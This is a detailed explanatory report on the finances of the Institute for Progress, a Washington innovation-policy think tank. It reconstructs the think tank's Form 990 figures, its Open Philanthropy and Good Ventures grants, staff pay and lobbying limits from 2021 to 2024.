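# The Institute for Progress: Form 990 finances and Open Philanthropy funding

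## The think tank, its tax returns and its first funders, 2021 to 2022

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on innovation policy, including high-skilled immigration, how the federal government funds science, pandemic preparedness and, in AI, chips, computing power and export controls. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it in 2021 as co-chief executives. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income and IFP can do only limited lobbying.

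Donations pay for almost all of IFP's work. The largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them. Open Philanthropy also runs a large programme on the risks of advanced AI, so how much of IFP's money it provides, and for what purpose, is relevant to judging IFP's independence on AI policy. That information is split between IFP's tax returns and the funders' own records, which do not always match.

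### Founding and name

Both founders came from the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, where Stapp had been director of policy and Watney director of innovation policy. They announced IFP on 20 January 2022 in *Progress is a policy choice* (Stapp and Watney, 2022), writing that its mission was to "accelerate scientific, technological, and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future".

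The economist Noah Smith interviewed Stapp and Watney about the launch on his blog, Noahpinion (*Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress*). Watney named metascience (the study of how science itself is funded and organised), immigration and biosecurity as the first three areas, but not AI. He said the effective altruist flavour of the second half of the mission statement was "intentional". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Watney wanted to borrow its habit of picking issues that are important, tractable and neglected. Stapp added that IFP took no money from corporations and listed its individual and foundation donors on its website.

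The organisation's legal name once reflected its link to the movement. It launched as the Institute for Progress, but its first tax return, republished from Internal Revenue Service data by the website Siviq, gives its name as the "Institute for Progress and Altruism". Stapp signed that return in February 2023, more than a year after the launch, so the public and legal names differed for some time. It is unclear when the legal name changed. IFP reported no significant changes to its governing documents on Form 990 for 2021, 2022 or 2024. If it reported the name change there at all, it probably did so in the return for 2023.

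IFP also changed how it described its work. In its returns for 2021 and 2022, IFP said it carried ideas to Washington from two communities, effective altruism and progress studies (the study of what makes science, technology and living standards advance). The programme text for 2023, which the nonprofit database Cause IQ's *Institute for Progress* reproduces, mentions neither community. There IFP stresses that it works with policymakers of all political leanings, and it gives its aim as making it easier for the country to "build the future". IFP gave no reason for the new wording in its filings. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor, collapsed in November 2022. IFP still used the old wording in the return it filed a full year later, which suggests that the collapse did not prompt the change.

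### What a Form 990 reveals and hides

Most US tax-exempt organisations must file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year, and anyone may read it. Part I summarises income, spending and staff on one page. Later parts give more detail, and lettered schedules cover particular matters such as donors, lobbying and related organisations. The form is a good guide to how much an organisation took in and spent, although the totals need to be interpreted with some care. It is of little use for finding out where the money came from.

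IFP uses accrual accounting, which means it records income when a donor makes a firm promise and costs when it incurs them, regardless of when the cash moves. Suppose a donor unconditionally promises $3 million in December and pays it in three yearly instalments. The recipient reports the $3 million (less a small discount for the wait) as income in the year of the promise, carries the unpaid part on its balance sheet as a grant receivable, and reports no income from that donor in the following two years. Reported revenue can therefore rise and fall sharply even when the cash arrives steadily. IFP had no receivables at the end of 2021 or 2022, so its reported income and cash receipts were much the same in those years.

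Donors' names are the biggest gap. A charity lists its large donors for the IRS on Schedule B, but the public copy leaves them out. In the data files for IFP, the word "restricted" replaces every name, address and amount on that schedule. Private foundations, however, must list each grant they pay on their own return, the 990-PF, with the recipient and the amount, so a foundation's gift to IFP can be found there. Individuals don't file a public list of their gifts, so there is no public record of a gift from a person's own money unless the donor or recipient announces it.

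IFP has a sister organisation, IFP Action, which dates from 2022 and keeps separate accounts. It is a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), which lets it lobby freely. Stapp and Watney lead it too, without pay. According to Grantable's *IFP Action*, a profile built from IRS filings, it had revenue of $500,006 in 2022 and expenses of $399,746, including a $385,000 grant that it made. Cause IQ's *Ifp Action* lists a $500,000 grant to it from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund for immigration reform. That grant was very probably its entire funding for 2022, since its only other income was $6 from investments. IFP's own return names IFP Action as a related organisation and reports no transfers between the two, but its totals don't include IFP Action's finances. IFP Action's revenue that year was equal to half of IFP's.

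IFP's tax returns become public long after the periods they cover. The IRS received the first return, which covers 27 August to the end of December 2021, on 10 March 2023, over fourteen months after the period closed. The returns for 2022 and 2023 each arrived on 15 November of the following year, the last day the standard extension allows. Publication takes some time after that. IFP does not shorten the wait by posting the form on its website, and Charity Navigator, a group that rates charities, marks it down for this in its profile *Institute for Progress*.

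### The first two returns

For 2021, IFP reported revenue of $1,900,000, all from contributions, and expenses of $159,934. It had existed for four months and had three employees. In 2022, its first full year, revenue fell by about half to $970,114, expenses rose more than sevenfold to $1,201,769, and it had ten employees, according to the copy of the return at Siviq.

| | 2021 (from 27 August) | 2022 |
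|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,900,000 | $970,114 |
| Expenses | $159,934 | $1,201,769 |
| Surplus or deficit | $1,740,066 | −$231,655 |
| Net assets at year end | $1,740,066 | $1,508,411 |
| Employees | 3 | 10 |

IFP collected its start-up money before it had staff to spend it on, then drew on that money once it hired them. As a result, its income halved in 2022 and it ran a deficit of almost a quarter of a million dollars, but it still held about $1.5 million at the end of the year, enough for fifteen months at that year's rate of spending. For an organisation that raises money in a few large grants, expenses and net assets are better measures of financial health than annual revenue.

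### Open Philanthropy's grant of October 2021

One grant accounts for most of this early money. *Institute for Progress*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's public grants database, lists a grant of $2,215,000 over one and a half years, recommended in October 2021. The money was for research and advocacy on policies relevant to several of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking areas, such as immigration policy and scientific research. Open Philanthropy files the grant under innovation policy. The stated purpose does not mention AI, which fits the three areas that Watney named at the launch.

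The figure was originally lower. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Institute for Progress* (2022), last edited on 19 July 2022, gave the grant as $1.6 million and cited Open Philanthropy's database. Open Philanthropy notes that it updated the amount on 19 September 2022, but does not say why. The increase was roughly $615,000, so a list of grants from the summer of 2022 would understate the early funding by more than a quarter.

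Good Ventures' page for the grant, *Institute for Progress*, gives two different amounts. The summary at the top lists $2,115,000, but the paragraph below it, which repeats Open Philanthropy's description, gives $2,215,000. Neither funder explains the $100,000 difference.

Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 gives a firmer figure, listing a payment of $715,000 to the "Institute for Progress and Altruism" to conduct research and advocacy on public policy issues. Tuna signed on as president of the foundation that year and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, both unpaid. The wording of the payment's purpose matches the October 2021 grant, and the payment was made during that grant's eighteen months or shortly afterwards, so it was presumably a later instalment. Because Good Ventures' accounting year overlaps two of IFP's, the filing alone does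 not show whether IFP received the money in 2022 or 2023.

The grant was about half of one percent of Open Philanthropy's recommendations for 2021, which *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger 2022) put at over $400 million. IFP's revenue for 2021 and 2022 together was $2,870,114. If IFP booked the whole grant in those two years, Open Philanthropy supplied 77 percent of that revenue.

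### The other early donors, and a refund in 2024

The EA Forum entry also lists the other donors as of July 2022: Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University's Mercatus Center; Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; Bankman-Fried; and the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that FTX had set up that year. The entry gives an amount only for the Future Fund's gift, which was $480,000. Cause IQ also lists $300,000 for general support from Building a Stronger Future, Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

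The three entries connected to FTX may overlap, so their amounts can't safely be added together. The forum's editors treated the Future Fund and Bankman-Fried as separate sources, with Bankman-Fried's money in addition to the $480,000. The $300,000 from Building a Stronger Future could well be that additional money, listed under the foundation's name. It could also be an instalment of the Future Fund's grant, if the foundation paid it on the fund's behalf. IFP's FTX-linked money would total $780,000 in the first case and $480,000 or less in the second, depending on whether the fund ever paid the rest of the grant. The public grant lists give no payment dates that would show which is correct. Even the lower figure would be large next to the $970,114 that IFP reported for all of 2022.

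After FTX went bankrupt, the people running its estate asked recipients of the company's donations to give them back. IFP's tax return for 2024, in Siviq's copy, lists a $150,000 "loss on refund of contributions". IFP's auditors counted the sum as an expense, but on the Form 990 IFP subtracted it directly from net assets, so it does not affect the headline spending figure for that year. IFP did not say who received the refund, why, or in what year the original gift was made. The refund could have been a repayment to the FTX estate or unspent project money given back to another donor, which is routine for charities.

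### The mismatch in the 2022 return

IFP's 2022 return contains two different totals for that year's contributions. IFP reported $970,000 in Part I and $2,545,000 on Schedule A, where a charity reports its donations over several years. The difference is $1,575,000.

Part I is the more credible of the two. IFP had its 2022 accounts audited, and Schedule D, which reconciles the return with the audit, lists audited revenue of $970,114, the same as in Part I. The balance sheet also matches Part I. Adding Part I's income to the cash at the start of the year, subtracting its expenses, and adjusting for small changes in unpaid bills and other assets gives the year-end cash to the dollar.

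The difference is too large to come from mixing in IFP Action's money, since that organisation's revenue for the year was only $500,006. It also cannot be a promise of future money, because IFP had no receivables and its auditors would have counted such a promise as revenue.

On Schedule C, which covers lobbying, IFP gave its total spending for charitable purposes as $2,778,071, against $1,201,769 in Part I. The difference is $1,576,302, within $1,302 of the gap in contributions, so income and spending are both higher in the schedules than in Part I by almost the same amount. This could have happened if IFP received about $1.6 million on behalf of another body and passed it on, since auditors leave such money out of an organisation's own revenue. The preparer could also have filled in both schedules from an early draft of the accounts and never updated them. Both explanations are inferences.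 IFP reported no grants paid in 2022, which counts somewhat against the first, and it offered no comment in Schedule O, the place for explanatory notes.

The practical effect was small. A charity's lobbying limit depends on its spending, and the higher spending figure raised IFP's limit from about $195,000 to $288,904, but IFP reported only $22,592 of lobbying. Schedule A is used for the public support test, which distinguishes charities with broad backing from private foundations, and a new charity does not have to pass that test in its first five years.

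### What Schedule A implies about the large donors

The public support test in Schedule A also reveals something about the donors whose names are hidden on Schedule B. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support, and the charity has to subtract whatever each donor gave above that limit. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full.

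For 2021 and 2022 combined IFP entered total support of $4,445,114, which makes the allowance $88,902 per donor, and it subtracted $1,948,294. Adding the allowance back once for every large donor gives the total that those donors contributed. IFP's contributions came to whole thousands of dollars in both years, and three is the only plausible number of donors that gives a whole number of thousands here:

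$1,948,294 + (3 × $88,902) = $2,215,000

This exactly matches Open Philanthropy's October 2021 grant. The same calculation for 2021 alone adds an allowance of $38,000 for each of three donors to the $1,386,000 subtracted, which gives $1,500,000. The two totals differ by $715,000, the amount of the payment in Good Ventures' tax filing.

If the match is real, IFP received $1.5 million of the grant in 2021 and the remaining $715,000 in 2022, and Open Philanthropy provided 79 percent of its revenue in 2021 and 74 percent in 2022. But a single donor gets only one allowance, so the grant would have had to reach IFP through three separate payers, or the preparer would have had to apply the allowance three times by mistake. Alternatively, the three were Good Ventures and two other donors, perhaps including Building a Stronger Future, and their gifts together happened to equal the grant. Two exact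 matches make coincidence hard to believe, but the returns cannot rule it out because the names on Schedule B are blacked out.

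## The 2023 Open Philanthropy grants and the swing in reported revenue

IFP began 2023 with about $1.5 million and no promised money on its books. In March, Open Philanthropy committed more than five times that amount. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists three grants to IFP totalling $9,341,660 over three years. They were for general support, so IFP could spend the money as it saw fit. Good Ventures instead lists a single grant of $7,800,000 over the same three years, dated March 2023.

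### Three grants and two recipients

The gap between the two figures is $1,541,660. IFP Action reported that same amount as its entire revenue for 2023, according to Cause IQ:

$7,800,000 + $1,541,660 = $9,341,660

The match suggests that Open Philanthropy put both organisations' money under IFP's name, and records from the donor's side support this. Open Philanthropy has its own 501(c)(4) arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, whose grants can pay for lobbying. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Tuna as its president and Moskovitz as a director. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile for fundraisers that draws on the fund's tax returns, lists two grants to IFP Action: $1,200,000 for research and development on "various public policies" and $341,660 for "AI policy". These total $1,541,660 and bring the number of grants to three, including the $7.8 million one.

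Kindora dates both grants to 2024, which is probably a year too late. Cause IQ's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists grants of $11,500,000, $7,734,777 and $2,977,361 alongside the fund's accounts for 2023, but Kindora dates the same three amounts to 2024. The fund's 2024 return, in Siviq's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, includes no grant to IFP Action.

The $341,660 grant is the first known Open Philanthropy money for either organisation with AI as its stated purpose. It is under 4 percent of the total. In the description of the main grant, Good Ventures says IFP works on high-skill immigration, metascience and biosecurity, and doesn't mention AI. Open Philanthropy classed that grant under innovation policy, not its AI programme. But the main grant was general support, which IFP could also spend on AI, so the size of the earmarked grant is weak evidence of how much of the award went to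 AI work.

IFP Action received its money up front and spent it slowly. Its assets at the end of 2023 were all cash, and it raised no contributions in 2024. According to Siviq, it still had $1,211,645 at the end of 2024, enough to last more than six years at that year's rate of spending.

### Three years of money in one year's revenue

IFP's revenue rose from $970,114 in 2022 to $8,198,072 in 2023, an increase of 745 percent. It then fell 87 percent to $1,075,917 in 2024. Spending rose in both years.

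The swing in reported revenue comes from accrual accounting. IFP recorded the whole $7.8 million as income in 2023, when Open Philanthropy promised it, although most of the cash came later. The balance sheets in Siviq's copies of the 2023 and 2024 returns show that IFP was owed $5,212,051 at the end of 2023 and exactly $2,600,000 a year later. These balances fit three yearly payments of $2.6 million, with the first in 2023, the second in 2024 and the last still due at the end of 2024. The other $12,051 owed at the end of 2023 would be from other sources. No other donor could have owed the $5.2 million, because IFP recorded only $398,001 in other contributions in 2023.

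The unpaid money is easy to miss in the 2023 filing because IFP entered it under accounts receivable, which charities normally use for unpaid bills, and left the line for pledges and grants blank. IFP started using that line only at the end of 2024.

To see what IFP had to live on each year, the grant can be spread evenly over its three years. That means taking two instalments out of 2023 and putting one of them into 2024:

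2023: $8,198,072 − $5,200,000 = $2,998,072

2024: $1,075,917 + $2,600,000 = $3,675,917

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $970,114 | $8,198,072 | $1,075,917 |
| Revenue with the grant spread evenly | $970,114 | $2,998,072 | $3,675,917 |
| Expenses | $1,201,769 | $3,079,238 | $3,597,698 |
| Reported surplus or deficit | −$231,655 | $5,118,834 | −$2,521,781 |
| Surplus or deficit with the grant spread evenly | −$231,655 | −$81,166 | $78,219 |
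| Net assets at year end | $1,508,411 | $6,482,015 | $3,658,868 |

On this basis, the $5.1 million surplus and the $2.5 million deficit both disappear. Over 2023 and 2024 together, IFP's adjusted revenue and expenses differ by less than $3,000, on spending of almost $6.7 million. Counting the three years month by month from March 2023 would lower adjusted revenue for 2023 to about $2.6 million and leave 2024 unchanged.

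IFP's adjusted revenue roughly tripled in 2023. The 745 percent figure exaggerates this growth because it compares one year of ordinary income with three years of a single donor's money. The reported fall in 2024 is even more misleading, because adjusted revenue rose by 23 percent. Contributions other than the $7.8 million more than doubled, from $398,001 to $949,304. When an organisation has one dominant multi-year grant, its reported revenue growth mostly reflects when the donor signed the agreement.

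The distortion affects automated ratings such as Siviq's, which rank IFP in the 99th percentile of similar nonprofits for revenue growth in 2023 and in the 1st percentile in 2024.

Under US accounting rules, a charity can record a multi-year grant as revenue all at once only if the later payments are unconditional. Because IFP did this with its three-year grant, Open Philanthropy probably had no right to withhold the second and third instalments if it disliked a position that IFP took. This gave IFP more freedom than a grant renewed every year, although IFP would still have had a reason to keep its largest donor happy as the grant neared its end.

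### What IFP had left at the end of 2024

Net assets of $3,658,868 would cover about a year of spending at the 2024 rate, but $2.6 million of that was the instalment that IFP had not yet received. Cash was down to $102,969, but IFP held another $779,305 in money market funds, which are nearly as easy to spend.

IFP also reported $2,726,376 of its net assets as donor-restricted at the end of 2024, up from none a year earlier. The restriction could reflect the timing of payments rather than new conditions from a donor, because accountants generally treat money due in a future year as restricted until it falls due. The last instalment accounts for all but $126,376 of the total. However, two instalments were outstanding at the end of 2023, so IFP should have reported a restriction then too. The change probably reflects a correction in how IFP classified the grant.

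Some of the fall in net assets came from adjustments to earlier periods, which were not recorded as expenses. IFP deducted $145,230 in 2023 and $151,366 in 2024 this way, without explaining either adjustment. The $150,000 refund of contributions was in addition to these adjustments.

### The public support test

A charity of IFP's type normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public to pass the public support test. IFP did not yet have to pass because it was new, but on its 2024 return it counted 89 percent of its total support since 2021 as public ($12,150,741 of $13,671,813).

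This share is surprisingly high for an organisation with one dominant funder. The 2 percent allowance for each private donor was $273,436 on that return. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so if it had paid the $7.8 million directly, almost none of that money would have counted.

IFP excluded only $1,441,564. Adding back one donor's allowance gives a round number, and the 2023 return gives the same one:

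2024 return: $1,441,564 + $273,436 = $1,715,000

2023 return: $1,462,136 + $252,864 = $1,715,000

The two returns show that IFP counted only one private donor above the limit. The allowance rose by $20,572 between them, and the excluded amount fell by the same amount. It would have fallen by twice as much if two donors had been over the limit. IFP counted $1,715,000 in gifts from this donor, with nothing new in 2024. The donor was probably Good Ventures, whose known payment of $715,000 would leave $1 million for 2021.

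Whoever it was, $1,715,000 is too little to include even one instalment of the 2023 grant, so IFP must have treated most of the $7.8 million as coming from a source whose gifts count in full, such as another public charity. A donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants, would fit. The charity is legally the giver, so its grants count as public support even when a single wealthy couple supplied the money.

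The route greatly affects IFP's public share. If Good Ventures had given both the $1,715,000 and the $7.8 million, IFP would have had to exclude $9,241,564, reducing its public share to 32 percent, just under the one-third threshold. The share would have been about 23 percent using the lower figure for 2022 contributions in Part I. IFP would not automatically have lost its public charity status in either case, since a charity can qualify with as little as 10 percent if it can show that it operates like a publicly supported one. There is no evidence that anyone chose the route for this reason, and donors use such funds for many other reasons.

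The payments are harder to find. Good Ventures' tax return for July 2022 to June 2023 covers the month of the award, but the known payment in it is the $715,000. That payment is also first on Cause IQ's list of IFP's donors. The list appears to be in order of size, which would mean Cause IQ had found no $2.6 million instalment from any donor. Cause IQ last added to the list in January 2025 and may have missed later filings. Searches of donors' returns also have to cover two names, because IFP ticked the change-of-name box only on its 2023 return.

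Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity that runs many donor-advised funds, is another candidate. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists it as one of IFP's donors in 2024, alongside Fidelity's charitable gift fund and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Impala's profile includes a summary written by ChatGPT, so the listing is not proof. Siviq's copy of the community foundation's 2024 return shows no grant of $617,000 or more to IFP, so the second instalment did not come from there in a single payment. The first instalment could have come from there in 2023, or both could have come from a different fund. Money also moves between these charities. The community foundation's largest grant in 2024, $1.59 billion, went to National Philanthropic Trust, which also runs donor-advised funds.

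No donor's return has confirmed that the grant came through a donor-advised fund, so this remains an inference. IFP's preparer could have left the 2023 grant out of the calculation by mistake. The preparer carried the doubtful $2,545,000 for 2022 contributions into both later returns, and should have counted a second donor over the limit if IFP booked all $300,000 from Building a Stronger Future as private money. But overlooking the largest gift in IFP's history two years in a row would be a much bigger error, so a public charity more likely paid the grant.

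### A second look at the October 2021 grant

The $1,715,000 also changes the likely size of Open Philanthropy's first contribution to IFP. On the 2022 return, the excluded amount implied three large donors with combined gifts of $2,215,000, the same as Open Philanthropy's October 2021 grant. If one of the three gave $1,715,000, the other two gave $500,000 between them. Neither was included in the 2023 calculation, when the allowance rose to $252,864, so neither can have given more than that, and the simplest explanation is that each gave $250,000.

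Open Philanthropy's total could then include the $500,000 that its Action Fund gave IFP Action in 2022, since $1,715,000 plus $500,000 is also $2,215,000. Open Philanthropy probably combined its grants to the two organisations in its database entry for 2021, as it did in 2023. The three donors' gifts would then match the grant only by coincidence, because two unrelated sums were both $500,000.

This reading fits all the returns without assuming that Good Ventures paid through three separate bodies. It lowers Open Philanthropy's share of IFP's revenue for 2021 and 2022 from 77 percent to about 60 percent.

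### Open Philanthropy's share of IFP's income

IFP's contributions from 2021 to 2024 total $12,017,305 in Part I of its returns and $13,592,305 in Schedule A. The difference comes entirely from the 2022 figures. Open Philanthropy's share depends on which total is right and on how much of the October 2021 grant went to IFP itself.

| Amount of the October 2021 grant that went to IFP | Share of Part I total | Share of Schedule A total |
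|---|---|---|
| $1,715,000 | 79% | 70% |
| $2,215,000 | 83% | 74% |

The range is therefore 70 to 83 percent. The best single estimate is 79 percent, because IFP's audited accounts agree with Part I and the public support figures are more consistent with the smaller grant. All four percentages assume that IFP recorded the full $7.8 million in 2023 and that neither Open Philanthropy nor its funders gave anything else in those years. An undisclosed gift from Moskovitz or Tuna, whether personal or through a donor-advised fund, would raise the share.

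Open Philanthropy's share is somewhat lower, about 73 percent of the money IFP had received, if the instalment still unpaid at the end of 2024 is left out. The share is higher if IFP Action is included, since Open Philanthropy's two entries total $11,556,660, or 82 percent of the two organisations' combined contributions over the four years.

Other donors gave IFP an estimated $2.5 million in that time. Besides the early supporters, the clearest example is the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds scientific research. Cause IQ lists a $248,730 Sloan grant for a platform to connect federal agencies with researchers who study how science works. The project is in metascience, one of IFP's original areas, and has no stated link to AI.

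These donors mattered more in 2024 than the fall in revenue suggests, but they gave far too little to replace Open Philanthropy. Even if they gave all $949,304 of that year's new contributions, the money would have covered only about a quarter of IFP's spending.

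## Spending, pay and lobbying through 2024

IFP spent three times as much in 2024 as in 2022, mostly on its own staff. It reported ten employees in 2022, fourteen in 2023 and sixteen in 2024, according to Siviq's copies of the returns. These counts include everyone on the payroll at any point in the year, so the team at any one time was probably somewhat smaller.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
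| Employees | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Staff costs | $781,266 | $1,436,725 | $2,341,538 |
| Grants to other organisations | $0 | $551,220 | $196,165 |
| Consultants, rent, travel and other costs | $420,503 | $1,091,293 | $1,059,995 |
| Total expenses | $1,201,769 | $3,079,238 | $3,597,698 |
| Staff costs as a share of the total | 65% | 47% | 65% |

Staff costs, including payroll taxes, pensions and health insurance, averaged about $78,000 per employee in 2022 and $146,000 in 2024. Raises and senior hires explain part of the increase. IFP was also still building its team in 2022, so some people probably worked only part of that year, which would lower the 2022 average.

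Staff costs rose by 84 percent in 2023, but their share of spending fell because other spending grew faster. IFP began making grants that year and more than tripled its spending on consultants, from $149,014 to $514,645. Total spending rose by 17 percent in 2024, but spending on IFP's own work, which excludes grants, rose by 35 percent.

IFP still spent heavily on consultants in 2024, paying them $453,725 even without counting technology and web contractors. Three average employees cost about as much, so people outside the staff count could have done a good deal of IFP's policy work. IFP paid its largest contractor, Hwang Industries LLC of New York, $115,000 for "consulting" but didn't report what the work was about.

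### Programmes, management and fundraising

IFP reported 2024 expenses of $2,868,554 for programmes (80 percent of the total), $538,935 for management (15 percent) and $190,209 for fundraising (5 percent).

This split depends on how IFP allocated its staff costs. In 2023 and 2024 it assigned 80 percent of every pay-related cost to programmes, 15 percent to management and 5 percent to fundraising. The ratio may be a fair estimate, but IFP applied this one assumption to the whole staff instead of adding up each person's hours. Moving five percentage points of staff costs from programmes to management would cut the programme share from 80 to about 76 percent. The fundraising figure of $190,209 is particularly hard to interpret because most of it is the automatic 5 percent of staff costs, and only $600 went to professional fundraisers.

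The programme share fell from 83 percent in 2023 because IFP made fewer grants in 2024, and grants count entirely as programme spending. Without grants, the share was 79 percent in both years, so the decline is not a sign of growing overheads.

These figures don't show how much IFP spent on AI. Charities are supposed to describe their three largest programmes separately and give the cost of each. IFP reports all its work as a single programme, which it describes without mentioning AI or any other policy area.

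### What the co-chief executives earned

Charities report two pay figures for each person they name. Reportable pay is roughly the taxable pay on the employee's annual wage statement, including any bonus. Total pay also includes retirement contributions and untaxed benefits such as health insurance.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapp, reportable pay | $163,125 | $202,500 | $246,008 |
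| Stapp, total with benefits | $178,256 | $220,026 | $266,345 |
| Watney, reportable pay | $163,125 | $202,500 | $240,362 |
| Watney, total with benefits | $182,733 | $222,654 | $271,382 |

The 2024 figures include a $20,000 bonus each for Stapp and Watney, neither of whom received one in 2022 or 2023. Excluding the bonuses, Stapp's reportable pay rose by 12 percent in 2024 and Watney's by 9 percent, after a 24 percent rise for both in 2023. Watney's reportable pay was lower than Stapp's in 2024, but his total was higher because his untaxed benefits were worth about $10,700 more.

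IFP's board approves the pay of its two founders, Stapp and Watney, who hold two of the five board seats. The other three directors are unpaid. The founders' combined pay fell from 30 percent of IFP's spending in 2022 to 15 percent in 2024 because spending grew much faster than their pay.

### The best-paid employees

Neither founder was IFP's best-paid employee in 2024. That was Amy Nice, the immigration counsel. A charity has to name its officers and up to five other highly paid employees, and IFP named these five:

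| Employee | Role | Reportable pay, 2024 | Total with benefits, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Nice | Distinguished immigration counsel | $250,000 | $283,598 |
| Santiago Ruiz | Senior editor | $138,071 | $163,435 |
| Brian Potter | Senior infrastructure fellow | $137,151 | $158,827 |
| Jeremy Neufeld | Senior immigration fellow | $141,179 | $155,621 |
| Tim Fist | Director of emerging technology policy | $140,686 | $147,720 |

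Nice and Neufeld, who both work on immigration, received 48 percent of the five employees' combined pay. Fist, the only one with an AI-related title, received 16 percent. On this evidence, immigration looks like a higher priority than AI.

The evidence is weak, though. Ten people at IFP earned more than $100,000 in 2024, so the list leaves out three of them, along with all the lower-paid staff and the consultants. A team of several junior AI fellows would not appear. Nice's salary may also reflect what an experienced immigration lawyer can earn elsewhere more than how much IFP prioritizes immigration.

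Job titles also separate subjects that overlap in practice. *Meeting US Defense Science and Engineering Workforce Needs* (Nice, 2024) discusses how much the national security sector relies on foreign scientists and engineers. The Institute for Progress lists among its immigration work a March 2025 joint submission on the role of international talent in the federal government's AI Action Plan.

In 2023, IFP named everyone who earned more than $100,000, and neither Nice nor Fist was among them. IFP was therefore expanding its senior staff in immigration and technology at about the same time.

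Lucidodata, a website that compiles pay from tax returns, calculates that IFP's top pay rose 27 percent between 2023 and 2024, but this compares Watney's pay in 2023 with Nice's in 2024. The site also calculates that IFP's top pay was 8 percent of expenses, against a median of 12 percent for 435 social science organisations. The lower percentage does not mean IFP pays modestly, because the percentage tends to fall as an organisation grows and the category is broader than think tanks.

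### Grants to other organisations

IFP made no grants in 2022. In 2023 it gave away $551,220, or 18 percent of its spending. Dartmouth College received $367,994 and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, received $180,041. In 2024 IFP's grants fell to $196,165, of which Dartmouth received $189,139 and the University of California $7,026.

Dartmouth received three-quarters of the money over the two years. IFP described the purpose of its Dartmouth and Federation grants only as "support for research", without naming the subject or the researchers. It also reported regular contact with the recipients about their use of the money and their findings, which sounds more like commissioned research than a donation. Grants to outside organisations made up about 11 percent of IFP's spending in 2023 and 2024, and none of that money can be tied to a particular policy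 area.

### The lobbying limit

A charity risks its tax-exempt status if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its activities, a vague standard. Most charities can choose the expenditure test instead, which gives them a limit in dollars. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit cannot exceed $1 million. It is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest. For IFP's $3,597,698 of spending in 2024, that gives:

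$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + (5% × $2,097,698) = $329,885

IFP reported spending $46,130 on lobbying that year, which was 14 percent of its limit and about 1 percent of its total spending. It also spent little on lobbying in the earlier years, although the limits it reported for those years contain errors.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying reported | $22,592 | $34,194 | $46,130 |
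| Limit reported | $288,904 | $195,177 | $329,885 |
| Limit calculated from total expenses in Part I | $195,177 | $303,962 | $329,885 |

The 2022 limit is too high because of the unexplained spending figure in that year's return. The 2023 limit is too low. In Siviq's copy of the 2023 return, IFP left that year's lobbying figures blank, and it supplied them only a year later. The 2023 limit it then gave exactly matches the correct limit for 2022, so the preparer apparently used the wrong year's spending. The $34,194 could also belong to another year. But even if all three lobbying figures were for the same year, their total of $102,916 would be well under any of these limits.

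### What counts as lobbying

All of the lobbying IFP reported in 2022 was grass-roots, and all of it in 2024 was direct. Federal tax regulations define grass-roots lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation by affecting public opinion. Direct lobbying is aimed at legislators, their staff and other officials who help to write legislation.

Much of a think tank's work falls outside both definitions, even when it is meant to change policy. A charity does not have to count nonpartisan analysis, study or research as a lobbying expense, according to Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules*. A guide from the Collective Impact Forum, a network for community organisations, says such a report may take a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own view. It may not directly urge readers to act.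 A briefing for congressional staff on how AI chips work is also not lobbying if the speaker takes no position on specific legislation.

Contacts with government officials about non-legislative matters are also exempt. In June 2024 IFP signed a joint letter asking the Department of Homeland Security to add fields to its list of science and technology degrees, which affects how long foreign graduates can work in the United States. The letter sought a policy change but was not lobbying under tax law. The exemption also matters for AI because the Commerce Department sets export controls on chips largely through regulations. IFP could work extensively to influence those rules without reporting any lobbying expenses.

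### IFP Action and the $46,130

IFP Action, which can lobby without these limits, spent $180,929 in 2024 and had no employees. According to Siviq, it spent $107,500 on "government relations" and $46,130 on other professional fees. The remaining $27,299 covered accounting, insurance, office and legal costs. In its first two years, IFP Action mainly gave money to others. After the $385,000 grant in 2022, it spent $212,136 in 2023, including a $120,000 grant to the Humanity Forward Foundation, according to Cause IQ.

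In their 2024 returns, IFP and IFP Action reported the same amount, $46,130, as IFP's direct lobbying, IFP's income from "shared services" and IFP Action's professional fees. IFP Action also reported that the two organisations shared staff and facilities. The most likely explanation is that IFP's employees did the lobbying and IFP charged IFP Action for their time. If so, IFP Action was meant to pay for the work, even though IFP counted it towards its own limit, and adding IFP's lobbying to IFP Action's spending would count the same work twice. IFP may also have had no separate record of lobbying hours and reported the whole shared-services bill as lobbying, in which case part of the $46,130 may be for office space or administration.

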